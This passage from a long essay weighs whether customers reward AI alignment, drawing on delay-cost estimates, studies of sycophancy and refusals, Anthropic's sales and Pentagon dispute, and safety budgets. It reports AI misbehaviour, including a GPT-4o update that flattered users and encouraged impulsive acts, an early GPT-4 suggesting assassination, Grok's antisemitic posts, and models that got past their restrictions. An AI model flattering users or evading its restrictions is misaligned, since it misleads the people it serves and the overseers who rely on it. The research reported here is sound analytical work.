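- *d* is the number of days of delay;
- *a* is the added profit per day;
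- *r* is the share of that profit that the developer recovers later;
- *L* is the future profit from existing customers who leave for good;
- *K* is the cost of idle chips.

The table applies this to a hypothetical 30-day delay at a company of Anthropic's size. It assumes that the company later recovers half the added profit, that it loses customers who provide 1% of existing revenue and would otherwise have stayed for two years, and that chips costing $10 million a day stand idle.

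| | Cost of a 30-day delay |
|---|---|
| All revenue for 30 days (the mistaken estimate) | $5.5 billion |
| Added profit, with nothing recovered | $384 million |
| Added profit, with half recovered later | $192 million |
| The same, plus the customers who leave for good | $1.1 billion |
| The same, plus the idle chips | $1.4 billion |

Customers who leave for good account for only 1% of revenue, but losing them costs about $930 million, almost five times the unrecovered profit from the delay itself. A developer should therefore worry less about the length of a delay than about whether customers have a better alternative in the meantime. Anthropic's customers had little reason to leave during the June suspension, whereas people who discovered chatbots through ChatGPT in late 2022 could not compare it with Claude, which was not yet available.

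Idle chips can be expensive because developers commit to paying for them years ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for computing, an average of over $27 million a day. A pause in training would leave only some of that computing unused, and perhaps none if the chips could serve customers. If demand were as high as OpenAI's was in September, moving chips from training to serving customers could bring in money.

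The cost of idle chips is also easy to count twice. If a developer makes up for a pause by renting extra chips and its next model is on time, the pause costs it the extra rent but no sales. If it rents no extra chips, every later model may also be late, and the cost of the idle chips is the sales lost to those delays. If the next four models were each 30 days late, and each would have added the same $12.8 million a day, the developer would lose about $1.5 billion in total before any recovery. Adding the rent on the idle chips to that total would overstate the cost, because the developer would have paid that rent anyway.

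Under the decision rule, a developer that bears a tenth of any harm gains from a delay costing $384 million only if it averts more than $3.8 billion of harm, assuming the work has no other costs or benefits. For a delay costing $1.4 billion, the threshold is about $14 billion.

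## What users prefer when they compare models

Alignment work that delays a model can still pay for itself if customers value the result (*G* in the decision rule). One way to measure this is to show people answers from different models and ask which they prefer. These tests can hide the brand and leave out the price, so they isolate people's opinion of the answers better than sales figures do.

Users may reward alignment that they can see and that helps them immediately, but penalise alignment that restrains them or protects someone else. That would explain much of the disagreement about buyers.

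### A small aligned model against a large unaligned one

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT are the best-known evidence that alignment can make a model more attractive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the judgements of 40 contractors, who had also supplied the training data. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

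The computing power a model needs for each token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the small InstructGPT model costs less than 1% as much to run as GPT-3. On Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of about −99%. Raters preferred InstructGPT even though alignment had lowered some of its benchmark scores. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a text (21% against 41%).

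OpenAI chose the raters with a screening test, and they were not paying customers. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The prompts may still have favoured InstructGPT, because they came mostly from people who were already using an early version of it and wrote their requests as instructions.

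In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warned that these preferences don't account for content restrictions. Following instructions is the part of alignment that benefits users, for example when they ask for a summary, but they get nothing when the model refuses a legitimate request. The InstructGPT result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that all alignment deters customers, but it provides little evidence about refusals.

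### Sycophancy

People also reward some behaviour that developers try to train out of their models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how sycophancy affects people seeking advice about personal disputes.

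In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had done something readers of an online forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that a human had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

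The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
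| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Some of the harm fell on the other person in the dispute. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This harm is a small example of an externality, because neither the user's rating nor the developer's revenue reflects it.

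The live chat is weaker evidence than it first appears that users prefer bad advice. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Some participants had probably behaved well in their disputes, so they had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged who was wrong, but participants had less at stake in them.

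A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first tested all four on standard questions, then assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy topics with one of them. The ratings in the table are on five-point scales.

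| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers after a user argued for a wrong one | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Respectfulness, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

The objective version was the most reliable under pressure but the least popular. The two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the default, which already agreed with users often. A developer therefore has little to gain by making a typical chatbot more flattering, but may lose approval by making it more candid. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this, because their sycophantic chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models did.

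Naveed and Fain's participants had little chance to notice the objective version's advantage. They were discussing opinions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and could not see how the model had done on factual questions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Their writing improved by similar amounts whichever version they used, so the objective version had no visible benefit there either. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. If the problem was tone, developers could fix it without giving up accuracy.

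### From approval to training

User approval also affects how developers train models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbot answers. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on the ratings to the ordinary Llama model and to one that received a description of the user. The preferred models were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants may have preferred them for reasons other than these traits, but the experiment shows that training a model on what people like can make it more sycophantic.

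OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

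Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later said that the launch had been "the wrong call".

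The episode is evidence that the market can reward misalignment, since early users liked the misaligned model and their approval helped get it released. But OpenAI withdrew the model within days once the flattery was obvious, as one would expect if companies quickly fix the faults that customers notice. The withdrawal doesn't prove that OpenAI feared losing customers, because it also had safety concerns, particularly about mental health.

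Less obvious sycophancy can last much longer. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When forum readers had judged someone in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases. Participants in the experiments described the sycophantic advice as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical advice, so many probably didn't notice the flattery.

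After the episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems such as deception block a launch, even if users liked the model. It had previously used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. Its 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise.

### How refusals affect votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. The categories included ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request seems harmful or inappropriate; technical refusals, where it lacks the ability or information, such as today's gold price; and disclaimers, where it gives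 a warning but still tries to help.

| | Share of all answers | Votes won | Votes won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because many votes were ties. After Pasch accounted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21. Voters seem to mind refusals more when the model is unwilling to help than when it is unable to.

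Ethical refusals lowered a model's overall win rate by only about one point, because the 37-point loss applied to 2.7% of answers. Some of these refusals may have been unnecessary for safety, since about 70% were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The filter can miss dangerous requests, but a developer could probably recover much of the lost point by refusing more selectively.

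Voters were somewhat more tolerant of ethical refusals when the filter had flagged the prompt. These refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for other prompts. Some voters may accept a restriction that protects other people. But the other model may have refused flagged prompts more often, leaving voters without a helpful answer to choose, and these figures don't adjust for that.

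Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to estimate how moderation affects competition. Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often. This let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts, as the customer-demand version of the argument would predict. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models could gain market share if every model had to follow the same moderation rules. A common rule could therefore lower the commercial cost of caution for proprietary developers, but it could also weaken competition.

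The wording of a refusal strongly affects how users react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared flat refusals with other ways of handling potentially harmful requests in an experiment with 480 people. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than half. The way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether people thought its behaviour ethically appropriate, while the user's reason for asking explained less than 0.1%.

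Explaining a refusal also makes users more satisfied with it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explanations raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Even with explanations, people who saw refusals were slightly less satisfied on average across all the answers they saw than people who saw no refusals. Refusals did not make people significantly less satisfied with the model's genuine answers, which suggests that one refusal need not lower satisfaction with the rest of a conversation.

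These results suggest that people object more to getting no help than to safeguards themselves. A developer can reduce the penalty by having the model offer partial help or explain a refusal, but partial help is not always safe. Even general guidance on making a biological weapon could be dangerous, so the developer may have to accept an unhappy user in that case.

### What people say they would pay

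No choice experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people would pay for a safer or better-aligned AI model. The closest, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), is about privacy. It surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Each respondent was shown six pairs of hypothetical subscriptions and could choose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions differed in price and in how the company handled conversations.

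Researchers can turn such choices into dollar values. If a feature attracts as many people as a $5 price cut, it is worth about $5 to them. Zou's estimates were

- $11.20 a month for a plan in which no human reviews conversations;
- $6.46 for one without sponsored answers;
- $2.97 for one in which the company doesn't train models on conversations.

The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. All three features protect the user who pays for them, but none makes the model more honest or less likely to help someone hurt a third party.

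The largest figure, the amount Zou's respondents would pay to avoid human readers, suggests that some safeguards may put users off, because a company can catch misuse by having staff read suspicious conversations. The experiment did not distinguish safety reviews from other kinds, and people might object less if staff read only the few conversations a classifier flagged. Banks and law firms raised a similar privacy objection to Anthropic's retention of their data.

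*PRISM-X* also asked people the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. But the models differed in how developers had fitted them to users' preferences, so the bids cannot show how safety affects what people would pay.

Zou's method would work for alignment. One plan could offer an assistant that gives a false account of its work once in 100 tasks, and a more expensive plan could offer one that does so once in 1,000. This would give an estimate of *G* for honesty. Including a separate feature, such as stronger protection against other people's misuse, would show whether users pay for benefits that mostly go to strangers.

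### Why these preferences may mislead

People don't always act on what they tell a survey. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Part of the reason is that about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study gave the most accurate assistant the lowest ratings. Those participants never saw the accuracy scores, so they did not knowingly choose false answers.

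Short tests record a real reaction, but only the first one. Someone who enjoys hearing that an argument was all their partner's fault may think less of the chatbot if the relationship later ends. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. OpenAI's early user tests also failed to predict how its update would look after a weekend of wider use.

Style can also dominate a quick comparison. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that LMArena voters' tastes differed mainly in things like tone, length and formatting. Voters did tend to favour models with better benchmark scores, so their votes reflect more than presentation. But a voter who reads two answers for a minute will rarely notice a subtle error in one of them.

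These experiments don't record the preferences of people a model might harm. A visitor who asks for help with hacking can vote against a refusal without the computer's owner having any say. A company that buys AI for its staff may have to pay for an employee's mistake, so it may prefer a model that refuses or disagrees more often than the employee would like.

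## What buyers reward in the market

Preference tests last minutes and usually cost participants nothing. Purchases are better evidence because customers spend their own money and find out over months whether a model suits them. But customers buy a whole product. A company that pays for Claude gets its programming ability, its safeguards and Anthropic's reputation together, so the purchase alone doesn't show which of them led the company to buy.

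### The case that alignment sells

Some alignment work is likely to make advanced AI safer and also raises the company's profit, typically within a year. People in the field call this an alignment windfall. RLHF is the standard example, since it turned GPT-3 into a product that customers preferred. It can also remove liabilities. A tester of an early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, found that the model would suggest targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. Tools for inspecting a model's inner workings may be another windfall, because engineers can use them to look for both deception and ordinary bugs.

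Customers buy some products mainly for their reliability. Elicit sells an AI research assistant to people whose reputations depend on its answers. It splits a research question into small steps that a user can check, which makes the product both more useful and easier to supervise. But a company that discovers a profitable way to make its models safer has a reason to hide it from its rivals, which keeps the method from making their models safer too.

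A more ambitious argument is that developers will eventually have to solve alignment to sell very powerful models. Current training relies on people judging a model's work, and they can't judge 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. A business would hesitate to hand its operations to a system that might break the law, and no government would knowingly allow one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Governments were slow to react to covid and then shut down much of the world within weeks, and they might respond to dangerous AI just as abruptly. A developer that could show its model was safe could then sell it when its rivals couldn't sell theirs.

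On this argument, alignment would be valuable even if the crackdown were uncertain. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion in profit, and there is a 50% chance that the authorities will block it unless the developer can show that it is aligned. Work that lets the developer show this would be worth up to $5 billion, even if customers paid no more for an aligned model.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports part of this, because the US government forced a leading model off the market. But the government was concerned about misuse, and Anthropic didn't have to prove that the model itself was aligned before selling it again.

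Customers may also shape AI behaviour more than developers' own values do, because competition and the law constrain every company. If AI keeps improving gradually, this should remain true of far more capable models. People who hold this view accept that it could fail, because training is so expensive that only a few companies can compete, a government might take over the technology, and developers could become rich and powerful enough to disregard their customers. Even if the view is right, it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because what buyers want may harm other people.

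### Faults that buyers can't see

Buyers can reward alignment only if they can tell an aligned model from one that merely looks aligned. Suppose a company is choosing between two coding agents. One damages the company's files once in 1,000 tasks and the other once in 10,000, and each accident costs $5,000. Over 10,000 tasks a year, the safer agent saves $45,000, so a fully informed buyer would pay up to $45,000 more a year for it.

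The buyer is unlikely to be fully informed. A trial of 500 tasks may not reveal which agent is better, because the worse one has a 61% chance of causing no accidents and the better one has a 95% chance. If the company later traces only one accident in five back to the agent, the better agent will appear to save $9,000 a year instead of $45,000, and the developer can charge only for the $9,000. Preventing a fault that shows up only once models are much more powerful would add nothing to the price today.

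Volvo is a popular example of a company that made safety a selling point. It advertised crumple zones and airbags, which protect the people inside the car, usually including the buyer, whereas an AI model's safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people other than the buyer.

Government evaluators might find problems that customers miss, since they can test a model for longer and demand access to its inner workings. This is the best answer to the visibility objection, but it depends on good tests being ready before the dangerous models are. Until those tests are ready, developers who fix the visible faults may convince their customers and themselves that a model is safer than it is.

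### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it talks about safety more than its competitors do and has grown very fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that the company's final prospectus showed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The table's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from that total and the 45% growth in the third.

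| | Revenue |
|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Most of the customer details come from the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly 2,000 customers were paying Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were paying $100,000 a year.

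In late 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and so isn't a neutral source, estimated that Anthropic had about 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of the spending on coding. Large companies have a lot to lose from an unreliable model, so Anthropic's share fits the claim that alignment sells. But it fits equally well with the claim that Claude is good at programming. Menlo's estimates suggest that Anthropic's lead was largest in coding, and two of the company's biggest customers in 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, are coding tools.

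Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. If those five care mainly about code, that quarter of Anthropic's revenue is very little evidence about demand for safety.

Low prices don't explain Anthropic's growth well, because Fried describes its prices as premium and threatened by cheaper alternatives. The Fortune 500 customers could easily afford them, since Claude made up less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that an early investor in Anthropic said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Buyers were evidently paying extra for something, which could have been capability, reliability or both.

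Anthropic presents safety and sales as compatible. The cover of the prospectus ties the company's unusual legal structure to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and EconoTimes reports that Amodei, at the opening of trading on 19 November, hoped Anthropic's approach would encourage others to combine safety with commercial success. Mowshowitz found the prospectus less forthright. In his view, it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and mentions existential risk only briefly because Anthropic wants investors to see both a grand mission and a normal company. If safety were the main reason customers bought Claude, the prospectus would probably emphasize it more, since it was written to sell shares.

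Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's won't settle the question either. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that the two companies account differently for sales through cloud providers. When a customer spends $1 through a provider, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the provider's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own cut, about 20 cents. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers. If Anthropic used OpenAI's accounting and its cut were also 20 cents, it would report about $60 in revenue for every $100 it reports now.

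The prospectus also contains direct evidence of demand for what Anthropic forbids. According to Fried, 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking the company's policies or terms of service. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe much of it came from distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another one on its answers. These customers wanted Claude's capability and weren't deterred by its rules. If the share was similar in the third quarter, cutting them all off would have lost Anthropic around $1 billion in sales that quarter but saved the cost of serving them.

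Measuring what alignment contributes would require buyers' records of why they chose a supplier, including for bids that Anthropic lost. A cleaner test would track customers after Anthropic publishes an unfavourable alignment result for a model whose price and abilities haven't changed. If alignment matters to customers, those who read the result should buy less than similar customers who didn't.

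### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War. The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

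The talks broke down in February 2026. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

These restrictions differ from alignment because they limit what the customer may do with the model, and a perfectly aligned model could still guide a weapon. But the two overlap, since one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing was that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

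The Pentagon may have punished Anthropic less for its limits on use than for insisting on them in public. OpenAI, the rival that took the business, said that its agreement ruled out similar uses, and it soon added clearer limits on domestic surveillance. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, came to a similar conclusion. She wrote in August that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

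Consumers reacted in the opposite way. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the break. The app-analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's American downloads rose 51% in a day and that people deleted ChatGPT's app almost four times as often as the day before. This is probably the best evidence that some people choose an AI company for its principles, but it is hard to interpret. The dispute gave Claude a lot of free publicity, downloading Claude became a way to express an opinion about the president, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. The app was also free to download, and Anthropic would need about 830,000 people to subscribe at $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million.

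The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $200 million about every 26 hours. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic told the court in March that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. Some of these customers may have liked Anthropic's restrictions but worried about losing their own government contracts. Anintent cites a Fortune report that the case could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Microsoft, Google and Amazon limited the damage by continuing to offer Claude for work unrelated to defence.

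Many businesses took Anthropic's side in court. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporting briefs from industry trade associations, a group of "values-led investors", and employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Only one brief supported the government. But a company can object to how the government treats its suppliers without wanting Claude's restrictions for itself. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, concentrated on the uncertainty the ruling created for contractors.

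The two courts ruled differently because the government had relied on two separate laws. Lin ruled in August that one designation was illegal. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, which supported limits on the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Press Rundown reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, during the dispute. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* similarly reports that annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. A company with a product in such demand could therefore survive defying a powerful customer. The dispute also counts against the idea that developers' values hardly matter, because Anthropic kept its terms when dropping them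 was the easiest way to please this buyer. The growth can't show whether the dispute won or lost customers overall, since Claude's models were improving at the same time.

One could separate these effects by comparing defence contractors with similar companies that do no government work. Both groups saw the same news and the same new models, so any larger fall in spending among contractors would measure the effect of the legal threat. For consumers, one could check what share of the people who joined that weekend were still paying six months later, compared with those who joined a month earlier.

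### Image generators, Grok and open models

Safeguards were only part of the reason DALL·E 2 lost ground to Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which is Leike's example of safeguards driving users away. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 from April to September 2022, while Midjourney let anyone in from July and Stable Diffusion was free to download from August. By October, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, claimed more than 10 million daily users across all the services using the model, while OpenAI had reported 1.5 million for DALL·E 2. The waiting list was partly a safety measure, so caution did lose OpenAI users, but some of them would have chosen a free product whatever its rules were.

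Stable Diffusion itself later provided a better test. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, for which it had removed sexual images from the training data. Many users complained and stayed with the older version, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter. The developer and the price stayed the same, which makes this comparison much cleaner than Leike's, though still imperfect. The filter had also removed many innocent pictures of people, so the model drew bodies badly, and a new component for interpreting text made users' old prompts work less well. Some of the anger was therefore about a performance tax rather than the missing sexual content.

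Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known chatbot marketed as less restricted. The web-analytics company Similarweb put its share of visits to AI chatbot sites at about 3% in January 2026, slightly more than Claude's 2% and far below ChatGPT's 64%. These figures exclude people who use Grok inside Musk's social network, X, and businesses that use Claude through other software. X also gives Grok an audience that a new company would have to pay to reach, so even Grok's modest share may be due more to distribution than to looser rules.

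Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are used more in some places than in others. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between hundreds of models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic. About half of that third was role-play, for which people often want fewer refusals. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Menlo put the open-weight share of business use at only 11% that year, down from 19% the year before. Many people also choose open models because they are cheap or can be run without sending data to anyone.

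Open models allow a comparison that holds most of this constant. Hobbyists publish copies of these models that they have edited to suppress refusals. The original and the copy are both free, have nearly the same abilities and come from the same download sites. Comparing how much people use each would come close to measuring demand for fewer refusals. Raw download counts would understate that demand, because the original appears first and companies prefer official releases.

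### Customers' reactions to public failures

If buyers cared strongly about alignment, a scandal should drive them away. The best-known market reaction to a chatbot's mistake is weak evidence that they do, because it came from investors, when few people had used the product. Google's parent company, Alphabet, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot included a factual error. Investors were reacting to a clumsy launch and the fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

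An April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users caused no obvious loss of customers, and by October weekly users had risen from 500 million to 800 million. This mostly shows that users forgive a fault that the developer fixes within days.

Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many customers objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers almost immediately. GPT-5 also had technical problems at launch and gave shorter answers, so not all of them were asking for flattery. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But most users couldn't use GPT-4o without paying, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. A small group of users who care intensely can evidently influence a developer, whether or not what they want is good for them.

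Grok had more serious failures in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, in the same round of awards as Anthropic's. Another federal agency reportedly dropped a plan to offer Grok across the government, but it signed an agreement in September.

In January 2026, X users were generating large numbers of nonconsensual sexual images of real people with Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. That same month, xAI raised $20 billion, and the Pentagon said it would bring Grok into its networks. The pressure on xAI came mainly from governments acting for the victims, few of whom were customers who could cancel a subscription.

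OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve in September 2026, weeks after it disclosed that its models had got past their restrictions. Buyers may have trusted the repairs, been reassured by the pause, or wanted the best available model enough to overlook what had happened.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations with data on individual accounts, but not with total sales, because a company can lose cautious customers while gaining a larger number of others. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, so they can move work to another model within days of an incident. A useful study would follow businesses that already use two developers' models for the same tasks, and compare how they divide their spending before and after a failure by one developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are well placed to do this because their marketplaces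 sell competing models.

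## What developers spend on alignment and what they have given up

If customers pay for only part of alignment, a developer's budget should show whether the developer pays for the rest, but developers rarely publish such budgets. The figures that they release, or that former employees reveal, measure different things, from one team's computing power to the number of people who guard models against theft.

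### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its job was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

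The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. The company later said that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts that year to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant the 2023 capacity, a fifth of it was about 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get a fifth every year or a fifth in total over four years. If it meant a fifth in total, the team's yearly share would have been about 0.5% of the 2025 capacity. Both percentages would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

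Keeping the promise would therefore have hurt OpenAI most at the start, when chips were scarce and it could have used all of them for ChatGPT. The refused requests are better evidence of a trade-off than a low total would be, because they suggest the researchers had experiments ready to run. But Fortune's sources were anonymous, and product teams don't get all the chips they ask for either.

### Staff and running costs

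Headcounts are just as hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He described people giving up and leaving one by one, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI cut the budget. The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

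| | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of computing power secured by then | A promise to one research team |
| Anthropic, 2024 | About 8% of staff | Security and related work, such as preventing theft of the models |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 16 people, down from 30 | Work on long-term risks |
| xAI, 2025 | Two or three people | The safety team |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Roughly 20% of the inference being monitored | Computing power for monitoring models |

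None of these figures is alignment's share of a company's whole research budget. A developer could spend heavily on security and almost nothing on making its models honest. OpenAI's two 20% figures are also unrelated, since the first was for research into future systems and the second is for monitoring current ones.

The 2026 figure shows that OpenAI will accept a substantial overhead after a serious incident. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team before the launch of Fable 5, but that expansion was tied to a product it wanted to sell. Resources may be harder to get for work on problems that no current model has, as they apparently were for Superalignment.

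### What companies publish

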